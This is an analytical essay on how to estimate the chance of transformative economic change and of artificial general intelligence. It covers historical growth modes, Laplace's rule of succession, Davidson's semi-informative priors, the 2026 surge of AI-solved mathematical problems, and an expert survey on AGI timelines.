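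Supporters of the model also point to the spacing of major events. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. The model predicts equal gaps on average, even if some steps are much harder than others, because the deadline rules out long waits. But individual gaps should vary a lot. With five steps in 5.6 billion years, the average gap would be about 0.9 billion years, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion. The regular spacing is therefore consistent with the model, but the model does not strongly predict it.

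Mills and colleagues question Carter's assumption that nothing delayed our arrival. The air contained almost no oxygen for more than half of the Earth's history. People need at least 53–59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years. If the air stays breathable for another billion years, people appeared less than a third of the way through a breathable period of 1.4 billion years, which is not late. They propose that each major step was fairly likely once conditions allowed it, and that the conditions took billions of years to develop.

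Richerson and colleagues make a similar argument about farming, attributing its long absence to the environment rather than to the difficulty of the step. The evidence for Mills and colleagues' argument is weaker, however, because scientists still dispute whether low oxygen delayed the first animals. The rise of oxygen may also have been unlikely, which would make it a hard step itself. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to Carter's argument and do not claim to have refuted it.

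They suggest looking at the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, many of the older planets should have oxygen-rich air, and some should show signs of technology. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. Such planets could provide the repeated trials that Earth's history lacks, and astronomers can observe them whether or not anyone evolved there.

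## How often transformative change has happened

Forecasters have only three transitions to count (language, farming and industry), and the rate they calculate depends heavily on the start date. Farming and industry both began within the last 12,000 years, and two events in 120 centuries give a chance of about 1.7% per century. Including language extends the period to at least 135,000 years, and three events in 1,350 centuries give about 0.2%. Counting from 1750 includes only industrialisation, but one event in 2.76 centuries is a rate of 0.36 per century, which gives about a 30% chance of at least one transition in a century (1 − exp(−0.36)). The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest.

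### Windows that open at an event

All three windows start when a transition begins and count that transition, which makes the estimated rate too high. An economist in 1760 who counted one industrial revolution in the previous ten years would have calculated a rate of ten per century and expected another within about a decade.

If transitions happen at random at a constant rate, and an analyst estimates that rate by dividing k by the time since the k-th most recent transition, the estimate will on average be k/(k − 1) times the true rate. That is 50% too high when k is 3 and 100% too high when k is 2. When k is 1, the average is infinite, because the analyst may be looking back from just after a transition. When k is 2 or more, leaving the event that starts the window out of the count removes the bias. The estimates then fall to about 0.8% per century for the 12,000-year window and 0.15%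 for the longer one.

The window starting in 1750 then contains no events, but it is too short to show that the rate is low. Even if the chance of a transition were 66% per century, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 276 years.

With so few events, chance also has a large effect on the estimated rate. Two transitions in 12,000 years are reasonably consistent with any constant rate from about 0.2% to 6% per century.

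### Counting years lived

About four million people were alive around 10,000 BCE, compared with more than eight billion now. If transitions begin with people's ideas and experiments, a century today offers far more opportunities for one than a century did then. Total years lived by all people may be a better measure of these opportunities, which forecasters call exposure, than calendar years.

Estimates of past population are uncertain. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) relies on Edward Deevey's figures for the period before 10,000 BCE, which include one million people in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For later dates it mainly uses Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's estimates, which rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE and 720 million in 1750.

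If the population grew steadily between the estimates, people lived a total of about 0.34 trillion years between 135,000 and 12,000 years ago, 0.71 trillion from then until 1750, and 0.66 trillion since. With about ten billion people alive, the next century would add roughly a trillion more. The table shows the resulting chance of a transition in that century, alongside the chance based on calendar years.

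| Window | Calendar years | Calendar years, opening event left out | Years lived | Years lived, opening event left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1750 | 30% | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Last 12,000 years | 1.7% | 0.8% | 77% | 52% |
| Last 135,000 years | 0.2% | 0.15% | 83% | 69% |

When the count includes the opening event, the three windows nearly agree on years lived, because the amounts of human life between transitions are within a factor of about two of each other. With only three events, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

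The high percentages also depend on the assumption that a year of anyone's life, at any time, is equally likely to start a transition. If the ice-age climate ruled out farming, most of the years that hunters lived could not have led to it. If ideas get harder to find, a year of life today is less likely to start a transition than one in 1700. Counting calendar years instead assumes that a thousand times as many people are no more likely to start a transition, which is even harder to believe.

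### Growth in doublings of output

Economic growth is a third measure of exposure. Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate, faster than in the period before. His model uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years, expressed as the number of people that output could support at subsistence level.

Most of the estimates come from the economist Brad De Long, who inferred early output from population. For the distant past, Hanson substituted figures of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The second figure is doubtful because Roodman found that the area and population density in the original source imply nearly ten million people, and its author agreed that there was probably a mistake.

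In the simpler version of the model, output is a sum of exponential terms. All the terms exist from the start, but the fast-growing ones are at first too small to notice. Each eventually overtakes the slower ones and sets the economy's growth rate. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious historical meaning and seems to serve only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough to match the data.

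The other version needs only three terms, because it combines them with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. When a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. A larger a makes the changeover sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit has a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry it is 0.094. Hanson suggests that these modes helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry. This version has as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%.

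| Version | Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.7 |
| Sum | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Sum | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Sum | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | More than 6.3 |
| CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 |
| CES | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
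| CES | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

World output has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years, the doubling time that industry would eventually reach in the CES version. In that version, the world was only halfway through the changeover in 2020.

Counting doublings of output gives another estimate of the transition rate. The hunting, farming and industrial modes in the CES version have lasted about 27 doublings in total, including growth since 2000, with two transitions between them, or about 7% per doubling. If output keeps growing by 3.1% a year, it will double about 4.4 times in the next century, which gives a 28% chance of another transition.

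### When the next mode would arrive

Hanson went further and assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones. In the CES version of his model, farming grew about 240 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows about 150 times as fast as farming. If growth sped up by similar factors again, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

To estimate when this might begin, he assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as an earlier one. He also included the growth of animal brains before people appeared, when the size of the largest brain doubled about every 34 million years, roughly 16 times in all.

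| Method | Date if industry lasts as long as hunting or farming | Date if it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| CES, doublings of total output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the dominant term alone | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

Both dates calculated from total output and the two human modes had passed when he wrote in 2000, and no new mode had appeared. Counting only the growth of the dominant term moved those two dates about 80 to 90 years later. The sum version gave 1963, 2032 and 2066 from its three earlier economic modes, and 2162 from brain growth. The data don't show which quantity should stay constant from one mode to the next, so the dates only roughly illustrate what the model allows.

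Hanson's conclusions also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he thought the economy might change modes within about 50 years, with a doubling time afterwards of between one month and four years. In the May 2000 text, he put the doubling time at weeks and called a dramatic change within a century likely. In the abstract of another version, he gave a doubling time of "days, not years" but wrote that history only "weakly suggests" such a change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he rounded the number of doublings to nine for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. The next transition was therefore either overdue or, by comparison with brain growth, due by around 2075.

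### The model against growth up to 2026

Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold over the century. The sum version predicted 35-fold growth, while the CES version predicted only 22-fold because it placed the transition to industry in about 2060.

Both versions have since become less accurate. In the sum version, the industrial term should now dominate, with growth of about 4.7% a year. In the CES version, growth should have reached nearly 6% by 2026. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% for that year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

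Part of the gap comes from the data. Roodman explains that De Long multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. That adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, so the comparable figure for 2026 is closer to 3.8%. Growth is still slower than either version predicted.

However, slow growth is not strong evidence against a new mode, because in the model a new mode arrives with very little warning. In Hanson's example, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, when the growth rate is 6% higher than before, as if it had risen from 3.1% to 3.3%. A year earlier, the difference is less than 0.4%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

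### Continuous acceleration

The farming and industrial revolutions might instead be bumps in a single long acceleration. A simple formula for this makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ,

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, perhaps because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes less time. The doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and output reaches infinity on a definite date.

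In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had applied the same kind of formula to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population on that date was roughly 8.3 billion.

Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a change in climate could delay later inventions by centuries. In his preferred version, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that it never happens is about one in 10^69. Infinite output would break the laws of physics, so he takes the result as a sign that the formula leaves something out, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, a simulated economy accelerated and then collapsed to nothing.

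The results of Roodman's model also depend on the starting date. The model implies a 97.8% chance that humanity never takes off if it starts with estimates for a million years BCE, but makes a takeoff all but certain if it starts in 10,000 BCE. Roodman prefers the later start, partly because language may have changed how people developed technology.

His model also fits recent history poorly. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than it predicts, and growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly below its predictions. In the model without random shocks, output that grows at rate g reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years. To reach infinity in 2047, the economy would have to be growing by about 9% a year in 2026. At 3.1%, the date is about 2086, and it will keep getting later for as long as growth fails to accelerate.

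### What the old data can show

We cannot tell whether growth came in separate modes or accelerated continuously without good estimates of growth before 1500, which do not exist. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Ben Garfinkel, 2020) examines the claim that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. Garfinkel traced one widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off change around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

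A modest error in the population estimate for 1 CE can make the acceleration in growth disappear. On McEvedy and Jones's figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in 1 CE was 255 million, 50% more than their estimate of 170 million, the rates were 0.042% and 0.034%, so growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since one database gives a range of plus or minus 75% for that date.

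In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that these data are very unreliable, but argued that discarding them removes some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration as well as one piece of evidence for it. In his view, the remaining evidence still shows an obvious acceleration over the very long run and another since 1500. He also thought that three separate exponentials needed stronger support, because a model with more adjustable numbers can fit almost any history. The CES version has eight such numbers and Roodman's model has four.

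Christiano's objection is reasonable, but simplicity is weak evidence when both models predict faster growth than the world has had. Garfinkel's test covers only the case where the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, which corresponds to a B of 1, so evidence against that case does not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

The choice between these accounts may matter less for forecasting the future than for explaining the past. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that both leave room for another large acceleration this century. He admits there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. If industrialisation was a one-off change, history is evidence only that such changes can happen, and a forecaster has to go back to counting how often they have happened.

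### A looser definition

The count depends on what qualifies. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, which begin with much room for improvement and come to have many uses and wide effects across the economy. The list begins with the domestication of plants and animals and includes the wheel, writing, bronze, printing, the steam engine, railways, electricity, the computer and the internet. The last item, nanotechnology, was a prediction.

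Without that prediction and the opening event, the list has 22 technologies in about 11,000 years, which gives an 18% chance of at least one in any given century. Thirteen of them appeared after 1750, a rate of 4.7 per century. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next century is about 99%. Some of the increase probably comes from how people make such lists. The automobile and the internal combustion engine have separate entries, as do the computer and the internet, while a single entry covers the domestication of every crop from wheat to maize.

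François Meyer, a French writer on evolution, used a definition between these extremes. Roodman reports that in 1947 Meyer identified four upswings in human development, beginning in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. If we leave out the first, there were three upswings in 65 centuries, or about 4.5% per century.

A forecaster can use any of these definitions, but the forecast must be about the same kind of event as the count. General-purpose technologies arrive often, and most do not change how the majority of people work or multiply what each person produces. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson excludes fire, writing and computers from his list of transitions because they did not change the growth rate of their era. He also notes that growth between 1950 and 2003 was fairly steady, and that no single technology visibly changed it. The 99% chance of another general-purpose technology is therefore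 not the chance of another industrial revolution.

### Is "no change" the neutral forecast?

People often treat steady growth as the default and ask for special evidence from anyone who predicts something else. The recent record seems to support this, since output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820.

Over longer periods, assuming steady growth has produced poor forecasts. According to McEvedy and Jones's estimates and later United Nations figures, world population grew by 12% in the seventeenth century, 48% in the eighteenth, 81% in the nineteenth and 278% in the twentieth. Anyone who expected each century to match the previous century's growth rate would have guessed too low three times in a row. For this century, the same assumption gives about 23 billion people in 2100, which looks much too high, since the United Nations expects about ten billion.

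"No change" is also ambiguous until the forecaster says what stays the same. If annual output stays at its present level, it will be no higher in a century. If it rises by a fixed amount each year, equal to 3.1% of today's output, it will be about four times as high. If it grows at a constant rate of 3.1% a year, it will be 21 times as high.

Economists usually assume that percentage growth stays constant, but Roodman argues that theory gives little support for this. Population, capital and technology affect output, and output affects them in turn. In models that include this feedback, growth usually speeds up or dies away. It stays constant only if the economist assumes that something outside the model makes an input, such as technology, grow steadily. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also question constant percentage growth. Across countries and periods,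 they find strong evidence that productivity rises by similar amounts rather than similar percentages, so percentage growth slows over time. A country that adds 2% of its original productivity every year is growing by only 1% a year after 50 years.

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky shows that the economy cannot grow at a constant percentage rate forever. At 2% a year, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times as large after 8,200 years. At 3.1% a year, it would reach the same size in about 5,300 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so people would have to produce more than today's entire world output from each atom. Farming began more than 8,200 years ago, so growth at the present rate can occupy only a small part of a long human history.

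It is hard to believe that every atom in the galaxy could become as valuable as the whole present economy, even if people can value a song or an idea that takes almost no material to produce. Additive growth avoids this problem more convincingly. Adding 2% of today's output every year for 8,200 years would make the economy only 165 times as large, which does not obviously conflict with physical limits.

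Karnofsky therefore makes a convincing case that 2% annual growth cannot continue forever, but he does not show what will replace it or when. If this growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2%. It might also give way to a slow decline. *The End of Economic Growth?*, by Charles Jones, shows that in standard growth models a shrinking population can leave knowledge and living standards stagnant while humanity gradually disappears. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson writes that he now expects innovation to pause and the economy to decline for several centuries, starting in about 40 years.

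### How exceptional is this century?

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a different reason to start from a low probability. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), he considers the claim that the present is the most influential time in history, when people have the greatest opportunity to affect the long-run future. If humanity lasts for a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a one-in-a-million chance before we consider any evidence. Raising that to 10% would take evidence that is about 110,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill doubts that the usual arguments are that strong, since people can easily find plausible reasons to think their own time is special.

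Toby Ord, another philosopher, argued in reply to an earlier version that the centuries should not start with equal chances. Some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so they are more likely to happen early than late. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening in each century until it occurs, it has a 1% chance of happening in the next century but only about a 0.00004% chance of happening in the century a thousand centuries from now, because it will almost certainly have happened by then. The figure for the next century hardly depends on how long humanity could last.

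Our century is also unusual in how fast its economy grows. If growth of 2% a year can last for at most about 82 more centuries, then nearly all of a million centuries must have slower growth than ours. MacAskill can accept this and still ask for evidence that fast growth makes a century influential, but our unusual growth weakens the case for treating our century as a random draw from all of them.

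Karnofsky objects to using the low starting point against forecasts of transformative technology. He argues in his note on growth that such forecasts should not face an especially high burden of proof, because either account of past growth leaves room for another acceleration. MacAskill's one in a million is also the chance that no other century matters more than ours, whereas any number of centuries can contain a transformative change. Farming and industrialisation both transformed how people live, but they began more than 11,000 years apart, so at most one of them can have begun in the most influential century.

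## How base rates should enter a long-range forecast

Most forecasts of new technology concern something that has never happened. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, for example, so dividing the number of plants by seven decades of research gives a rate of zero, which few people would accept as a forecast. The best-known remedy is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century.

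### Laplace's rule and the unit of time

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Someone who has seen three sunrises in three days should not be certain of a fourth. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After S successes in T trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

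(S + 1)/(T + 2).

The answer is the same as if the observer had begun with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Three sunrises give a 4/5 chance of a fourth, and 70 years without a fusion plant give a 1/72 chance of one in the next year.

Laplace's rule needs separate trials, but time isn't naturally divided into them. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), of the research group Epoch AI, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and multiplies 11/12 by 12/13 and so on up to 20/21, which gives 11/21, or 52%. They have the same data, but their answers differ because, before looking at any records, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and Byron gave it only 1/11.

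Sevilla and Erdil therefore look for a starting belief that stays the same in any unit of time. It treats a hazard rate between 1% and 2% a year as just as likely as one between 10% and 20%. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years becomes

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1).

If the window starts with an event, the exponent is −S, which leaves that event out of the count. Both versions include one imaginary success, because otherwise a record of no events would give future events a probability of zero. Ada and Byron would now agree on 1/2.

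One example is the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and 2030. An estimate based on the date of the latest such earthquake is 52%, one based on the latest three is 62%, and one based on the 14 since 1906 is 56%. The estimates are close because large earthquakes in Chile are frequent relative to the forecast period.

Transformative changes are much rarer. The 12,000-year window that opens with farming gives a 1.6% chance of another in the next century, while the window that opens in 1750 gives 27%. The second window contains no transformative change once its opening event is left out, so the whole 27% comes from the imaginary success that the rule adds. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too aggressive when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. The previous gap, which lasted more than 11,000 years,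 is such a reason.

### Davidson's first-trial probability

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, shows how to include that kind of knowledge in the calculation. Davidson set out to estimate the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost, would exist by the end of 2036. He imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI. Each year the forecaster learned only how much research people had done and that nobody had yet built AGI.

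After 64 years of failure up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks that is too high, because in 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. People knew even then that ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly. An estimate that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 years of failure.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a number that the forecaster chooses, the first-trial probability f. If f is 1/300, the one imaginary success comes with 299 imaginary failures instead of one. Write b for the number of imaginary failures, which is 1/f − 1. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (b + n)/(b + n + 1). To find the chance that m trials in a row all fail, multiply m such fractions together. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (b + n)/(b + n + m).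 The chance of at least one success is therefore

m/(1/f − 1 + n + m).

For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, an f of 1/2 gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%, the same as Laplace's rule. An f of 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The number b is how many years the forecaster initially thought it would take to have an even chance of success, which is 299 when f is 1/300.

The 64 failures reduce one forecaster's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but the other's only from 1/300 to 1/364. The decades of attempts so far are therefore a weak argument that AGI must be far off. On this method, a forecast well below 5% has to come mainly from having expected, before research began, that AGI would take a very long time.

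The number of imaginary successes determines how quickly the forecast responds to failure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and sees 100 failures. With one imaginary success, the chance falls to 1/200, and with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson prefers a number between 0.5 and 1 because he thinks people should be very unsure how hard AGI is. Within that range, the choice makes little difference if f is small.

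### Four reference classes

Davidson used four reference classes to choose f. The last column of the table shows what each value would imply for AGI by 2036.

| Reference class | Limit or estimate for f | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technology that an established field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000 | Above 0.5% |
| The same class, cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
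| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9%, or 4.2% |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

He considers ambitious technologies the most informative reference class. He lists 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. To allow for this in his cautious estimate, he assumes a 25% chance of success within 100 years.

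The technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 provide a check on f. If a forecaster applied the same generous f to every ambitious project, the combined forecasts could imply several upheavals each decade. Davidson supposes that researchers are working on ten such technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years. He puts little trust in the exact limit this gives.

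He assumes there have been two transformative developments and spreads their probability over history in proportion to technological progress, not calendar years. AGI must be less likely than this class as a whole, since some other development could be the next to transform society.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data but, in his view, the least relevance. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them. A curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely, which implies that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year (ln 2 / 117).

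From these classes, Davidson estimated that f is between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He weighed the classes by judgment, without a formula.

He then measured exposure by research and computing power instead of calendar years. The number of AI researchers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so a calendar year contained more work than usual. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if each trial is a 1% increase in all the research done so far, and to 15% if each trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He counts percentage increases because he doesn't know even roughly how much research or computing AGI would need.

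His final estimate gives each of the three measures a weight of 30% and reserves the other 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting these weights for the failures up to 2020, he arrived at about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. A deliberately cautious version, with 20% for impossibility, gives 1% by 2036, and a bold one gives 18%.

The probability assigned to impossibility grows with each failure, as in the formula that combines "never" with "late". An initial 20% rises only to 23% by 2020 if f is 1/300, but to 67% if f is 1/10. So a higher f can produce a lower forecast. Starting from the same 20%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8% if f is 1/50 but only 5.9% if f is 1/10.

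### Objections to the method

Any technology belongs to many reference classes, so critics can say that the choice of class decides the answer. One of Davidson's reviewers proposed "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Most of these remain unachieved after thousands of years, so that class would suggest an f far below 1/3,000. Even within the classes Davidson used, raising f from 1/3,000 to 1/50 makes the forecast 24 times as high.

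He replies that several weak comparisons together can still narrow the range. That is true if the reference classes have different faults, and using four makes it harder to pick one for the answer it gives. But someone still has to judge which past projects resemble AGI. That judgment requires knowledge of the case at hand, so the outside view depends partly on the inside view.

The method makes extreme forecasts easier to examine. A sceptic who gives AGI a 0.01% chance by 2036 needs an f of about 1/160,000, and so must explain why anyone in 1956 should have expected research to take that long. An enthusiast who gives it 50% must also draw on evidence about AI itself, because with yearly trials since 1956 and one imaginary success, no value of f gives more than 20%.

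Another objection is that the formula treats every year as a trial that could produce AGI and gives 1957 the highest chance, although nobody could have built AGI then. Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI needs two independent achievements. To keep the chance of AGI within 100 years at 25%, each achievement needs a 50% chance in that time, which means an f of 1/100. The chance that researchers would have both is then 15% by 2020 and 20% by 2036. Given that they did not have both by 2020, the chance that they would by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 4.2% if AGI needs one achievement and 6.9% if it needs 100. Requiring more achievements lowers the chance of AGI in the early years and raises it in later ones, so the unrealistic trials make little difference to a forecast made after several decades of research.

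This reply works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose three are missing, each independent of the others, and attempts at each have failed for 64 years. Laplace's rule, which is generous, gives each a 20% chance of being achieved by 2036, so the chance of achieving all three by then is 0.8%. A well-informed view of what remains to be done can therefore matter more than any entry in the table of reference classes.

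Finally, f is a guess. Davidson admits this and thinks reasonable people could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. When f is well below 1/300, halving it roughly halves the forecast. As future work, he suggests improving the guess by listing what people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century and checking how well the method would have predicted it. The studies of old forecasts show that this would be difficult, since few people recorded the technologies they rejected.

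More seriously, the formula ignores progress, because its only input is that AGI has not arrived. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate would drop from 8% to 4.6%. With yearly trials and f at 1/300, a further year without AGI leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The forecast fell over the same period in which AI systems went from struggling with multiplication to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

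Davidson intended his result as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence. The usual method is to convert the probability to odds and multiply. A 2.6% chance is odds of about 1 to 37. If recent progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not, the odds become 10 to 37, or a 21% chance. Someone who started from 0.5% and accepted the same evidence would reach only about 5%. The result depends on both the base rate and the factor of ten, and both are open to argument.

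### When the process changes

A base rate is useful only while the process that produced it continues. Mathematics in 2026 shows how suddenly that process can end. If each notable conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, about 0.3 out of 100 should be solved in six months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months before December 2026, most of them during a wave of work by AI systems.

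AI Impacts sampled conjectures from Wikipedia, including many that mathematicians had settled long before, while djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Bergal also warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them. A fairer comparison for the 32 solutions is therefore djbinder's own count for earlier years, which totals fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, or less than one a year, with no more than four in any year. On that comparison, the rate rose more than 60-fold.

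Another sample also shows a large rise. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results OpenAI released in October 2026 after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The model made progress on 372 of them and fully solved about 234 of those (63%). At the old rate, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to settle that many. The model's success rate was much lower than the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier, so the rate evidently depends on which problems people choose.

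Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians have described the change as a phase transition, like water freezing. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a problem can receive more serious attempts in a week than it used to in decades. The half-life of 117 years came from a period when people did all the work and their numbers grew slowly. Calendar years were an adequate measure of exposure then only because the number of attempts per year changed slowly.

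A forecaster in 2020 could not have known when such a change would come but could have allowed for one. Suppose the forecaster had assigned a 2% chance each year to a development that would raise a conjecture's hazard rate from 1/170 to 1/2 per year.

| Years ahead | Chance of a solution at the old rate | Chance of a solution, allowing for a change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 20% |
| 50 | 25% | 71% |

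The 2% and the 1/2 are invented, but even a small chance of a change can matter more than the measured rate, especially in a long forecast. Estimating that chance requires its own base rate. Transformative changes are one possible reference class, because each altered the rate at which people produced other things.

A change in the rate shows up quickly in a large class of conjectures. At the old rate, 100 conjectures would produce one solution about every 20 months. If an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the rate has jumped to five a month, two solutions in a single month should raise that estimate to about 43%, and three to 99%.

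### Separate questions for "whether" and "when"

A forecaster can ask informed people instead of counting past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey separated doubts about whether AGI will arrive from doubts about when. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

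The survey's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. A median year of 2050 implies a 50% chance of recognition by then, if it happens before 2100, so the experts' two answers multiply to a rough overall forecast of 40% by 2050.

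| By | Chance, if the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would therefore be about seven years too early, because it would leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not recognise AGI this century. The product is only approximate, since the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

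These dates may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had been too slow and superforecasters slower still. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would be able to complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. Such errors are a reason to make the dates somewhat earlier, but they provide little evidence about the 80%.

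### Why "before 2100" is not "ever"

The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI never arrives, that it arrives after 2100, and that it exists but most panellists dispute that it meets the definition. In the survey, the median expert's probability that AGI never arrives is therefore at most about 20%, and could be close to zero.

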